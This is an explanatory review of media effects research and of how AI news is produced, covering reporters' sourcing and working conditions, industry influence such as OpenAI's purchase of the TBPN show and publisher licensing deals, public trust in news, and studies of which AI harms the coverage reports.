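# How news and technology media shape public understanding of advanced AI, and what is known about efforts to change the coverage

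## What media effects are and how they are measured

Most people know advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their likely successors, partly as a product and partly as news. Few have met an AI developer or read a technical report on a new model, so most learn how companies build these systems, what the systems may do in a few years and who wants to regulate them largely from mass media (general newspapers, broadcasters and news sites) and from conversations with people who learned it there. Officials and people in the industry also follow the technology press (specialist outlets, newsletters and podcasts). Media effects researchers study how all this material affects its audience.

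Coverage influences policy in several steps. Companies, researchers, campaigners and officials supply material to reporters and editors, who choose what to use. Some people see some of the published stories, and part of that audience changes its beliefs about AI or its sense of how much AI matters. Legislators and officials, who follow both the news and the polls, then give the issue more or less time and notice, which is called policy attention. Theories of policy change disagree about how this last step happens.

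The chain from coverage to policy can break at any step. A newspaper can run a hundred articles on existential risk from AI (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) that few subscribers open. Subscribers who read them may be unmoved, and even if voters become alarmed, their legislature may not act. A count of articles is therefore evidence only of what was published, and a poll that finds more worry is not by itself evidence that the articles caused it. Policy and audience reactions also affect coverage. A hearing on AI makes news, and an editor whose story about a misbehaving chatbot drew a large audience will probably commission another.

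### Agenda-setting and salience

Early research on election campaigns found little evidence that the press had much influence. After months of campaign news, most voters were simply more convinced of their original views, and a consensus that communication had "minimal effects" lasted for decades. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount this history in *Persuasion* (2009), a review of the evidence.

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people think are important, as opposed to what they think about them. In 1963 Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should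 concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that served the town. The emphasis the news gave to the main issues correlated with the emphasis voters gave them at .967, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it compares issues rather than people, and it rests on very few points, since the study's breakdown of the news names only five main issues. It also does not show whether the voters who read the most were the ones whose priorities changed. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued for it on the grounds that voters had no other view of the campaign. Hardly any voters meet a presidential candidate, so the press and the public could not just have been reacting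 separately to the same events. That argument only partly holds for AI. Almost nobody outside a few companies can watch an unreleased model being tested, but anyone whose employer has introduced a chatbot has some direct experience of AI, and might rank it high among the country's problems without reading the news.

Agenda-setting changes an issue's salience, which is how high it ranks among the problems people care about. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous but name rents as the country's biggest problem. This person is worried about AI, but it has low salience for them. Months of front-page stories could raise the salience of AI without changing this person's opinion of it.

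### Framing

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects, causes or remedies stand out. Researchers use the word for two different things. One is the equivalence frame, which states the same fact in different words. For example, a developer might announce that its model refused 95 percent of dangerous requests in a test, or that it complied with 5 percent. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) takes as its model the best-known experiment of this kind, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman presented participants with an imaginary disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Participants avoided risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and took risks when the same outcomes were described as lives lost.

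Emphasis frames differ in which facts they select. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes two that recur in AI news. The "social progress" frame presents AI as a solution to problems, as in a CBS News item from April 2020 about doctors using AI against the coronavirus. The "Pandora's box" frame presents AI as something that may get out of control. In coverage from March to October 2020, the paper found the social progress frame in 55 percent and the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent. These two frames usually imply a judgment about AI, but a frame doesn't have to. For example, a story about who controls AI and is accountable for it can support public funding for AI research on national security grounds, or a ban on government use of facial recognition.

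About nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments are emphasis frames, which stress different sides of an issue, according to a review summarised in Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (2025). Cacciatore and colleagues think this is a mistake and would keep the word "framing" for equivalent wordings of the same information. If one group reads about cures and another about catastrophes, the groups have received different information, and any gap between them may only mean that one text made the better argument. Brugman's entry also gives the reply that politicians and journalists regularly choose which side of an issue to show, so research limited to equivalent wordings would miss much of what they do. Even equivalent wordings can convey different information, since a speaker who says that two-thirds support a policy hints at approving of it. The reply seems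 right as a reason to keep doing the experiments, but it does not answer the objection about what they measure. A "framing effect" in a study of AI news is usually best read as the effect of one message compared with another.

Cacciatore and colleagues also argue that exposure to a topic should make it more salient for nearly everyone, whereas a frame works only on readers who already have a mental pattern that fits it. For example, a story about an AI escaping its makers' control will mean more to someone who already knows similar stories.

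### Cultivation

Many people know the story of machines that rebel from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Cultivation is the slow effect of such repeated portrayals on people's picture of the world. Gerbner et al., who developed the theory for television, describe the medium as a centralised system of storytelling whose drama, commercials and news present a fairly coherent set of images. The textbook *A First Look* gives a typical finding, in which heavy viewers estimated that 5 percent of society is involved in law enforcement and light viewers estimated 1 percent. By the same logic, someone who has seen murderous computers on screen all their life might come to think that intelligent machines normally rebel. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI that could match people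 across most intellectual work, and treats news and entertainment as separate pathways.

The associations in this literature are small. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 estimates of the link between social media use and people's attitudes and beliefs, and found an average of .123. If read as a correlation, this means social media use accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in those attitudes and beliefs. The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because few studies follow the same viewers over time. For example, the danger on a person's street may lead them both to fear crime more and to stay in and watch more television.

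### What each research design can show

To find out whether news coverage has made the public more worried about AI, a researcher might start with content analysis, the systematic coding of published stories for topic, tone, frame or sources. Done well, with coders who agree with each other (McCombs and Shaw reported agreement above .90), content analysis shows what outlets printed but not whether anybody read it.

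In a cross-sectional survey, researchers ask many people, once, what they read and what they think, which can show whether the two are correlated. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (2026), for example, found that heavier use of social media and of liberal mass media was associated with more positive opinions of AI. But opinions may instead shape what people read, a problem called reverse causation. People who already like AI may seek out news about it, and people who worry about it may read every article on the risks. Outlets also print what their readers want, so a newspaper may run anxious stories because its readers were already anxious. Either behavior produces a correlation between coverage and opinion even if coverage has no effect.

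Surveys also depend on people's reports of what they read, which are unreliable. For *Does the Media Matter?*, Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) recruited only households that said they received neither of Washington's two main newspapers. They sent the *Washington Post* a list of 965 of these households, and 75 were already subscribers, though perhaps only to the Sunday paper. Gerber and colleagues argue that surveys can overestimate media influence both because people misreport their exposure to news and because they prefer news that matches their views.

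A panel survey interviews the same people more than once. Brewer and colleagues used one and found that following technology news predicted change in a person's support for AI. Looking at change removes much of the bias from fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong love of gadgets. The design is even stronger when researchers code what each respondent's outlets published between interviews and check whether people who received more of a given message changed their opinions more. Even then, something else may have changed both how much people read about AI and what they think of it. For example, a translator who loses work to a machine will probably read more about AI and think worse of it.

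Pre-post designs are common because they are cheap. The organiser of a film screening or workshop asks the audience the same questions before and after, with no comparison group. The results show whether answers changed, but not whether the change came from the film or workshop, from something else that happened in the meantime, or from the audience's wish to give the organiser the expected answer. Outside news is not much of a worry over two hours, but it is a serious one over six months in which a major AI model appears.

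Random assignment addresses reverse causation because chance, rather than readers' existing worries, determines what they see. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different articles or videos and compare their answers. This can establish that a message is able to change what people say. The conditions are generally favourable, though, because participants are paid to attend to material they might have scrolled past at home and answer questions within minutes. Researchers need follow-up interviews to learn whether the change lasts or survives opposing messages.

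A field experiment randomly assigns people to different conditions in ordinary life, such as on a working news site or at their homes. About a month before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned 3,347 households in the state to receive a free ten-week subscription to the left-leaning *Washington Post*, one to the right-leaning *Washington Times*, or neither. Neither paper measurably changed what people knew or their stated political opinions. However, the *Post* raised the share voting Democratic by about 7 percentage points. The *Times* raised it by 6 points despite its slant, although that result was only marginally significant.

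The experiment also shows the drawbacks of a realistic design. Only 1,081 people completed the later interview, so the researchers could not reliably have detected an effect on the Democratic vote much below 7 percentage points, and many real media effects may well be smaller than that. People assigned the *Post* were also only 34 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they received it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a free subscription, and if many copies were thrown away unread, the effect of reading the paper must be larger.

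### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is an attempt to correct for this, and to make studies with very different reach comparable. It estimates the share of people not already convinced whom exposure to a message brings round. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it, apart from a factor of 100 to turn it into a percentage, as

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of the treated group that does or believes what the message urges, and yC is the same share in the control group. The shares of each group that received the message are eT and eC. The share who would have done or believed it without the message is y0.

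The formula follows from a model in which exposure is random and the message converts a constant fraction f of the unconvinced people it reaches. The convinced share of any group is then y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treated group's and solving for f gives the formula. Researchers rarely observe y0, so they usually substitute yC, which introduces little error if few people in the control group saw the message or if its effect was small.

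In an invented example, a newspaper sends a series on AI risk to a random part of a sample, and researchers later ask everyone whether they support compulsory safety tests. Support is 30 percent in the control group and 36 percent in the treated group. Half of the treated group read the series and nobody in the control group did, so the exposure gap is 50 points and y0 is 30 percent. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.06/(0.50 × 0.70), or about 17 percent. In other words, of every 100 people sent the series, 70 did not already support the tests, 35 of those 70 read it, and 6 of those 35 were persuaded by it.

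The correction can be large. A 2007 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, included in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review, estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote by about half a percentage point. Gerber and colleagues found that subscriptions to the *Post* raised the Democratic vote by 11 points among people who said they had voted. The persuasion rates are much closer, at 11.6 and 20 percent respectively, and the review puts partisan news in general at 10 to 20 percent. These figures come from elections. Rates might be higher for a subject as new as AI, because models in which messages work by changing beliefs mostly predict more persuasion when people are initially less certain, but this is only a prediction.

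The rate also depends on how researchers measure who was watching. Gerber and colleagues note that for Fox News it ranges from about 5 to nearly 30 percent, depending on the measure.

The formula has a deeper problem, described in Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018). It assumes that the people a message reaches resemble those it misses. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 80 percent of a control group votes, and that a leaflet reaches a tenth of the treated group and raises that group's turnout by 3 points. With yC standing in for y0, the persuasion rate is an impossible 150 percent. This can happen even with accurate data, because the leaflet may have reached mostly non-voters, while the formula assumes that only a fifth of its readers were non-voters. Jun and Lee show that, in general, f need not be the true persuasion rate of any actual population.

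Jun and Lee propose reporting a range instead. Its lower end is (yT − yC)/(1 − yC), which requires random assignment and the assumption that the message moves nobody in the opposite direction, but no exposure data. For the newspaper series, that gives 0.06/0.70, or about 9 percent. The upper end depends on how people who never opened the series would have reacted to it. If the researchers know how many people read it but not which ones, Jun and Lee's formula gives an upper end of 80 percent. The single figure of 17 percent holds only if readers and non-readers are alike.

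## How AI news is produced, and the part the technology press plays

A persuasion rate measures a message's effect on the people it reaches. Before a news story can reach anyone, someone has to pitch it to a reporter, and an editor has to decide it is worth running. In AI news, the people pitching stories often work for the companies the stories are about.

Journalists seem to learn about AI mostly from each other. In *From Hype to Reality*, Fermiano and Goerg (2025) asked 90 journalists in 32 countries for their main sources of information about AI. They conducted the survey for the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that trains and funds reporters. News sites came first, at 63 percent, and academic journals second, at 49 percent. Just under a third named posts by technology companies, and a similar share named the industry's public relations. These two figures probably understate how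 much company publicity reaches reporters, since the articles they read on news sites may be lightly rewritten press releases.

Fermiano and Goerg also interviewed 12 experts on AI, rights and the media, who thought reporters relied heavily on press releases and industry events. One complained that scholars who study AI end up talking to colleagues and students, because "the journalist is already in the company's conference".

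Chinese reporters describe a similar dependence on outside events. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 of them between February and September 2024, most from national, provincial or municipal outlets. They rarely pursued AI as a subject in its own right, and instead covered it in response to a summit, a product launch, a case of misuse or a new regulation. One said, "if AI is a hot topic at a forum, we cover AI".

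### Where the stories come from

Product launches are the easiest stories to get. The company publishes an announcement and, for an important model, may brief chosen reporters a few days early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Suppose it briefs ten reporters on Monday about a model due on Thursday. The reporters get three days, instead of an hour, to read the technical documents, question the developers and call outside experts. The company gets ten articles published at the same time, all by people who heard its explanation first. If the embargo also forbids reporters to show the material to outside experts, readers lose most of the benefit of the extra time.

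Research papers give a reporter methods and numbers that an independent scientist can criticise. Many appear as preprints, which researchers post online before other scientists have reviewed them. The researchers want attention from colleagues, funders and recruits. AI companies write many of the papers on advanced AI, so a preprint can also be a way to promote a product, and a reporter without technical training may not be able to tell.

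Leaks reveal things that companies would not announce. The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, listed some of its past scoops in a job notice for an OpenAI reporter, which Talking Biz News reprinted. The scoops covered unreleased products, executives' irritation at chief executive Sam Altman's management style, and internal forecasts of how fast the company would burn through its cash. The site also said it was first to report that OpenAI was reaching the limits of its traditional way of training models. The reporter gets an exclusive, and the source usually gets anonymity. The source may want to win an argument inside the company, warn the public or hurt a rival, and readers cannot tell which.

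Lawsuits can force companies to disclose emails or chat logs they would never have released voluntarily, and reporters may find these in the filings. The plaintiff also gets publicity for a complaint that presents only its own side. Reporters have found plenty of this material in suits against OpenAI, including those brought by the families of ChatGPT users who died by suicide and one by Elon Musk, an early investor, for $134 billion.

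An incident disclosure is a public report that an AI system misbehaved or was misused. It gives reporters a concrete event, which is scarce in a field full of forecasts. If a company makes the disclosure itself, it chooses the timing and wording and gets some credit for candour. Even stories about misuse can rely on the industry for expertise. One of Kuai's interviewees, assigned a piece on how to spot fraudsters' faked videos, interviewed the local police and technology company representatives.

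Interviews with technology executives used to be casual. The technology writer Steven Levy told the Columbia Journalism Review that in 1984 he phoned Microsoft to say he was visiting and was taken to see Bill Gates with no press officer in the room. Now, Levy said, even the head of a four-person startup may have a PR company that wants to sit in. An executive's prediction reaches a large audience and provides the reporter with a headline. One of Fermiano and Goerg's experts compared making such predictions to "throwing a big rock into the lake" and added that they are easy to report.

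Reporters disagree about how to treat these predictions. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about AI and Silicon Valley, defended Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, over a forecast that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. Sun said that Amodei believes it, which "doesn't mean he's right". Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, said that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Sun and Zitron could both be correct, because an executive can sincerely believe a forecast that also helps to raise money. Sincerity isn't evidence that the jobs will disappear, so reporters need evidence from outside the company to judge the forecast.

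### Working conditions on the AI beat

Few journalists cover AI full time. Cade Metz told The Objective that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "I was essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the *New York Times*. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites Shakeel Hashim's estimate that the world has about 20 full-time AI journalists and roughly 100 part-time ones. Hashim works for Tarbell, a centre whose fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell therefore has an interest in the number being low. The estimate must also depend on who counts as an AI journalist, and newsrooms have been trying to expand their coverage. Still, much AI news clearly comes from people who mainly do other work. Only two of Kuai's 18 interviewees had technology as their main beat.

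These reporters often find the subject hard. When asked what stops journalists in their region from reporting on AI in depth, 53 percent of Fermiano and Goerg's respondents chose a lack of training in holding AI to account, and 51 percent chose a lack of understanding of basic concepts. Only 18 percent chose too much hype. The respondents volunteered for the survey, and the Pulitzer Center runs such training, though it doesn't sell it. Half the respondents had never written a story about AI, so the answers may reflect the views of reporters who come to AI from other subjects more than those of specialists.

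Radhika Rajkumar, an editor at the technology site ZDNet, told The Objective that a reporter who does not know how a product works cannot check it against a marketing executive's claims. Sun had met technology journalists whose descriptions of ChatGPT were out of date because they had never used it. One of Fermiano and Goerg's experts described the opposite failing, in which sceptical reporters phone to ask for a quick explanation of why some system is bad. The expert thought this was no deeper than repeating a press release.

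Even knowledgeable reporters struggle to check a claim when the evidence is inside a company. The experts thought it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify AI developers' claims, because the companies treat their methods as trade secrets. Anyone can try a released chatbot, but if a reporter hears that an unreleased model has alarmed its developers, they can only ask more people who work there.

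Reporters value access to AI companies, and a company can withdraw it. A reporter who covers Apple told the Columbia Journalism Review that a good reporter should be able to work with a company for access and still get stories without it. This is harder on the AI beat because so few people know what the newest systems do. A reporter might soften a story to keep an interview, but this would be hard to detect in the published story, so it is more often suspected than proven.

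Where reporters live also affects what they hear. Sun wants more of them in the San Francisco area, near the companies, and told The Objective, "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco." Metz lives there but stressed the need to travel to places such as Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology differently. Most of Fermiano and Goerg's experts thought that AI reporting already came too much from Silicon Valley and too little from the places where poorly paid workers label data for AI systems. The disagreement is partly about which stories matter, because living in San Francisco makes it easier to learn what a laboratory will release next but harder to see how its last product affected a call centre in Manila.

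The pace of AI releases makes these problems worse. Marisa Porto, who holds a journalism chair at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow (*AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*) that coverage lacks follow-up. Reporters move to the next launch before anyone can find out whether a product works or whether people adopt it. Felix Simon, who researches news and AI, had earlier described a cycle that starts with wild expectations, moves to stories that are either utopian or dystopian, and reaches more careful coverage months later. If new models arrive every few weeks, coverage may never reach the careful stage for any of them.

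Reporters also follow each other. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* described a "swarming effect" to Straight Arrow, in which reporters feel as if the whole world is discussing a subject because their own social media feeds are. A newsroom can match a rival's story in an hour, whereas an investigation might take a reporter off the beat for weeks.

News sites have lost many of their readers from search engines. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) includes data from the analytics company Chartbeat on more than 2,500 sites, whose visits from Google search fell by 33 percent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. Technology publications may have lost a larger share. Growtika, a marketing firm, estimated that ten big ones had lost 58 percent of their Google traffic since early 2024, although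 an outside firm's estimate is weaker evidence than the sites' own records.

It is not clear how a news site's source of income affects its AI stories. Sites funded by advertising need clicks, and one of Fermiano and Goerg's experts said that articles about the latest iPhone draw huge responses online. Subscription sites have more reason to pay for an exclusive leak. The Reuters Institute says many publishers now care less about total reach than about a smaller, loyal audience. That could favour specialist AI reporting, though mainly for paying readers.

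### "AI" as a catch-all word

Several of Fermiano and Goerg's experts complained that journalists write about AI as a single technology. The term covers thermostat software, police facial recognition systems and models that write computer programs. These have different makers, uses and ways of going wrong, so a reader who learns that "AI" wrongly identified a suspect doesn't learn whether a chatbot can help design a virus.

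The experts also complained that reporters treat ChatGPT and similar language models as the whole of AI. Kuai found that the Chinese journalists, too, frequently equated AI with systems that generate text and images. One of these journalists noticed that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. Reporters therefore tend to use the term for whatever is newest, while still applying conclusions drawn from older systems.

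People who worry about advanced AI also complain about the coverage. *The Case for Journalism on AI* criticizes many outlets for dismissing talk of artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, as marketing. Fermiano and Goerg's experts objected that attention to existential risk crowds out coverage of bias, privacy and labour. The two sides disagree about which AI story deserves the space, but reporters would help readers follow either one by saying which system was involved and what it did.

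The loose use of "AI" also makes counts of coverage unreliable. Fermiano and Goerg searched English-language news from August 2022 to July 2024 and found only 17 percent fewer stories with "AI" and "technology" than with "Gaza", but 95 percent fewer with "AI" and "bias". The gap suggests that reporters gave little space to bias, though a story about a hiring program that rejects women might never use the word. The larger count also combines stories about advanced AI with stories about everything else sold as AI.

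### The technology press and its influence on other outlets

The technology press reaches fewer people than mass media but more of those who build, fund and regulate AI. The Information sells scoops to subscribers, Wired publishes long investigations, and many free sites mostly report new products. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News (2024)* found that product stories dominated AI coverage even more in the two specialist outlets it analysed than in general news, and that the specialists' main topics did not include social questions. Expertise evidently does not make an outlet critical. A site for gadget buyers will focus on products, and it depends on the companies for daily news.

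Intermedia agenda-setting is the influence of one outlet's choice of stories on what other outlets cover. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) summarises earlier research which found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* could set the agenda for other media, and that a national news agency did so in the Dutch press. Most of these studies began with an outlet that the researchers already suspected of leading, so they could easily have missed a small specialist one. The technology press could plausibly lead mass media on AI, but these findings cannot establish that it does, because the studies did not concern AI.

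If most journalists learn about AI from news sites, the outlets they respect have influence far beyond their subscribers. Fermiano and Goerg asked respondents which prominent outlets did strong AI reporting, and 27 percent named the *New York Times*. *Wired*, a specialist magazine, came second with 18 percent, ahead of the BBC and the *Guardian*.

Newsletters and podcasts have given individual writers some of that influence. Sun told The Objective that she almost never learned as much about AI from mainstream outlets as from Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack, though she writes a newsletter herself. In Fermiano and Goerg's survey, only 6 percent of respondents mentioned newsletters and 3 percent podcasts, but the true shares are probably higher because neither was on the list of answers and respondents had to think of them unprompted.

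People also carry ideas between the channels. *The Atlantic* recently hired Sun as a contributing writer on AI. Casey Newton runs the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork. The same person can therefore take an argument from a newsletter for a few thousand specialists to a national audience.

*Journalism Zero*, a study of platforms and publishers by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes newsletters and podcasts as ways for journalists to reach audiences directly and protect themselves from technology platforms. Technology companies can use them to reach audiences directly too. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz courted reporters in its early years, then soured on them after critical stories about itself and a company it had funded. The firm hired journalists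 and in 2021 launched its own publication, Future.com, which closed within a year and a half, but it continued to produce podcasts and blog posts. "Going direct", as the industry calls it, also weakens reporters' bargaining position, because an executive who can talk for two hours on a friendly show has less need of a newspaper interview.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), an interview show that streams live for three hours each weekday. The show began daily interviews in October 2024, and its hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, are former startup founders. The Next Web (2026) reported around 70,000 viewers an episode and listed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among past guests.

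The first news of the purchase came from OpenAI, which published a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its head of applications (OpenAI, 2026), while Altman posted on X. Axios quoted both the same day in *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) and said the deal showed OpenAI trying to shape the public conversation on AI. The *Financial Times* reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that TBPN had about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and was on track for more than $30 million in 2026.

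By April 3, The Next Web had published the *Journal*'s revenue figures with a sentence from Simo's message, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) had repeated the price and added an interview with Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive to whom TBPN would report. On April 4, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had no chief communications officer and raised the possibility that it had bought the show partly to hire the hosts. Two days later, Futrelle's opinion piece in *The Nation*, a political magazine, had to explain to readers what TBPN was. Futrelle credited the price to the *Financial Times* and took a scornful description of the show from the website Defector.

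The shared figures are direct evidence that reporting passed between outlets, in this case partly from newspapers to the technology press. The decision to cover the deal is weaker evidence of influence, because every outlet could see the same announcement. All of these accounts, including Futrelle's hostile one, also mentioned OpenAI's own promise that TBPN would keep its editorial independence.

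Simo gave two reasons for the purchase. She wrote that the standard approach to corporate communications "just doesn't apply to us" because OpenAI was driving a big technological shift and had a duty to create a space for constructive conversation about it. She also wanted the hosts' marketing talent for work outside the show. Lehane told Semafor that OpenAI would provide the resources to reach more people, and that the show would be more effective the more it was understood to be independent. Semafor's own explanation was that the story of AI had turned negative in much of the world outside Silicon Valley and that OpenAI wanted to change it.

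Judging by the price, OpenAI seems to have cared more about who watched the show than about the size of its audience. Futrelle compared the price with the $250 million that Jeff Bezos paid in 2013 for the *Washington Post*, which then sold around 450,000 copies on a weekday. If OpenAI paid $200 million, that was about $2,900 per viewer of an average episode, compared with about $560 per weekday copy of the *Post*.

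The promise of independence lets TBPN choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. But its staff also work on OpenAI's marketing, and OpenAI will close the show's advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. Sponsors had included Google's Gemini division, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Without sponsors, TBPN will depend financially on the company it is supposed to cover independently. Altman wrote, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us", but staff rarely need to be asked to go easier on their owner.

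None of this shows that the programme changed. To find out, a researcher could code the guests, the questions and the treatment of OpenAI and its rivals before and after April 2026, and do the same for a similar show that did not change owners. The study might find little change in tone, because TBPN was already friendly. The Defector writer whom Futrelle quoted thought it was already "indistinguishable from marketing". The sale might have a larger effect on who appears, if executives from rival companies stop coming.

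### Licensing deals, lawsuits and owners

Many news organisations have financial ties to AI companies without being owned by one. In a typical licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles in return for money, technology or links. According to Nieman Lab, OpenAI had ties with 19 publishers and journalism organisations by January 2025, including the Associated Press, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*.

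That month OpenAI also agreed to fund four new local Axios newsrooms for three years. ChatGPT would use Axios journalism in its answers, with attribution and links, and Axios could build products with OpenAI's technology. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, called the sum "significant" and said that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) presents the company's work with publishers as support for original reporting and stronger businesses. The Tow Center is more critical of the record of technology companies in general, whose funding for news has been sporadic and conditional.

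Other publishers are suing AI companies. The Pulitzer Center counts dozens of lawsuits worldwide, many over the use of copyrighted articles to train models whose summaries then compete with the originals. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, said in a 2026 speech listed by Aspen Digital that AI companies are making choices that "violate settled law". A publisher has a reason to welcome harsh stories about a company it is suing and to avoid them about a company it has a contract with. Journalists in Fermiano and Goerg's survey named the *Times* most often for strong AI reporting, so any slant in its coverage could spread.

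News owners can have their own interests in how AI is covered. The Pulitzer Center also points to reporting that the *Washington Post* had published unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns in favour of building more data centers. The paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which builds data centers on an enormous scale. *Media Capture* (2026), by the campaign group MediaJustice, treats ownership, funding and AI partnerships as ways technology companies gain power over the press.

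So far the evidence consists mainly of the ties themselves and individual cases like the *Post*'s editorials. A favorable article in a newspaper with a licensing deal proves little, because favorable articles are common. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, from the Reuters Institute, describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage of AI. One critical article doesn't prove that a publisher is free of influence either. Axios was taking OpenAI's money when it told readers that the company wanted to shape the conversation about AI, which shows only that the deal did not prevent that story.

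A better test would compare the change in an outlet's AI coverage after it signed a deal with the change over the same months at similar outlets that did not sign one. The comparison would have to allow for publishers that signed because they already liked the technology. It would also miss stories that editors never commissioned, and a commercial tie may have its greatest effect there.

### What reaches the public, and what people trust

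GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* reported that 70 percent of people across 26 countries in the 2026 Digital News Report thought media owners had undue influence on the news, and the same share said so of politicians and governments. These figures measure suspicion rather than actual influence, but that suspicion affects how people receive an AI story from an outlet with a stake in the industry.

The report covers about 97,500 people in 48 markets, roughly 2,000 in each. In 2026 social media and video networks became the most widely used source of news, at 54 percent, ahead of television at 52 percent and news organisations' own sites and apps at 51 percent. For news, 43 percent used Facebook, 34 percent used YouTube and 20 percent used TikTok. News podcasts were used by 11 percent, the same as a year earlier, and AI chatbots by 10 percent, up from 7 percent.

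These figures cover all news, not just AI news, and slightly overstate online use because the survey took place online. They also overlap, because a person who watches a BBC clip on YouTube is using a video network to get news from a broadcaster. The figures imply that many people will see a newspaper's AI investigation as a short clip or a post, perhaps from someone who has read only the headline. About 27 percent of people get some news from individual creators who focus on news, although most of these people also use traditional outlets.

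The news sources that are growing fastest tend to be the least trusted. Only 37 percent of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. Even fewer trusted news found through search engines (32 percent), on social media (22 percent) or in AI chatbots' answers (20 percent). Trust in established news brands held up better than trust in news overall. In the United States, 25 percent of people said they trusted most news most of the time.

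Chatbots are an unusual channel for AI news because the companies that run them are also the subject of the coverage they summarise. In Britain 4 percent of people use chatbots for news and 6 percent trust their answers, while in South Korea 14 percent use them for news. Across all markets, 42 percent of those who get news this way say they always or often click through to the original article, and the rest usually see only the chatbot's version.

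## What the coverage says and whom it quotes

Fast and Horvitz (2017) found that AI was a minor subject in the news until the early 2010s. Business voices led the British coverage that followed, according to Brennen and colleagues (2018). *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The three papers ran very few before 2016. The number peaked in 2019, fell for a few years and then jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) found the same jump when they compared 12 countries.

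### The harms that outlets report

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines which harms the news associates with AI. The researchers collected English-language articles that outlets in six countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news worldwide, using 31 terms from *New York Times* articles about AI and nine more from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The search returned 921,057 links. To exclude aggregators and press-release services, they kept only the 178,172 links to sites on an established list of news outlets. Their software could retrieve the text of 31,252 of these articles.

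OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then picked out 20,935 articles that described some effect of an AI system, good or bad. It summarised every negative effect it found in them and sorted the summaries into seven categories of risk. This produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. The researchers checked the model against small samples they read themselves. On 300 summaries, its sorting scored 0.90 on F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with missed items and false alarms. The search terms included "driverless car", "machine translation" and "virtual reality", so the results describe AI in a broad sense rather than advanced AI specifically.

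More than four-fifths of the articles could not be retrieved, because the page had disappeared or required payment or registration. That loss is unlikely to be random. *Forbes* supplied 836 of the final 12,385 articles and the *Guardian* 803, but the *New York Times* only 366. The eighteen sites that supplied three-quarters of the American articles include Hot Air, a conservative blog, but not the *Wall Street Journal*. The sample is therefore closer to what someone without subscriptions can read than to what the press as a whole published, and it probably underrepresents the subscription outlets that officials and people in the industry follow. If outlets tend to charge for investigations and give away shorter items, the loss also changes the mix of harms in the sample, and nobody can calculate by how much from the remaining articles.

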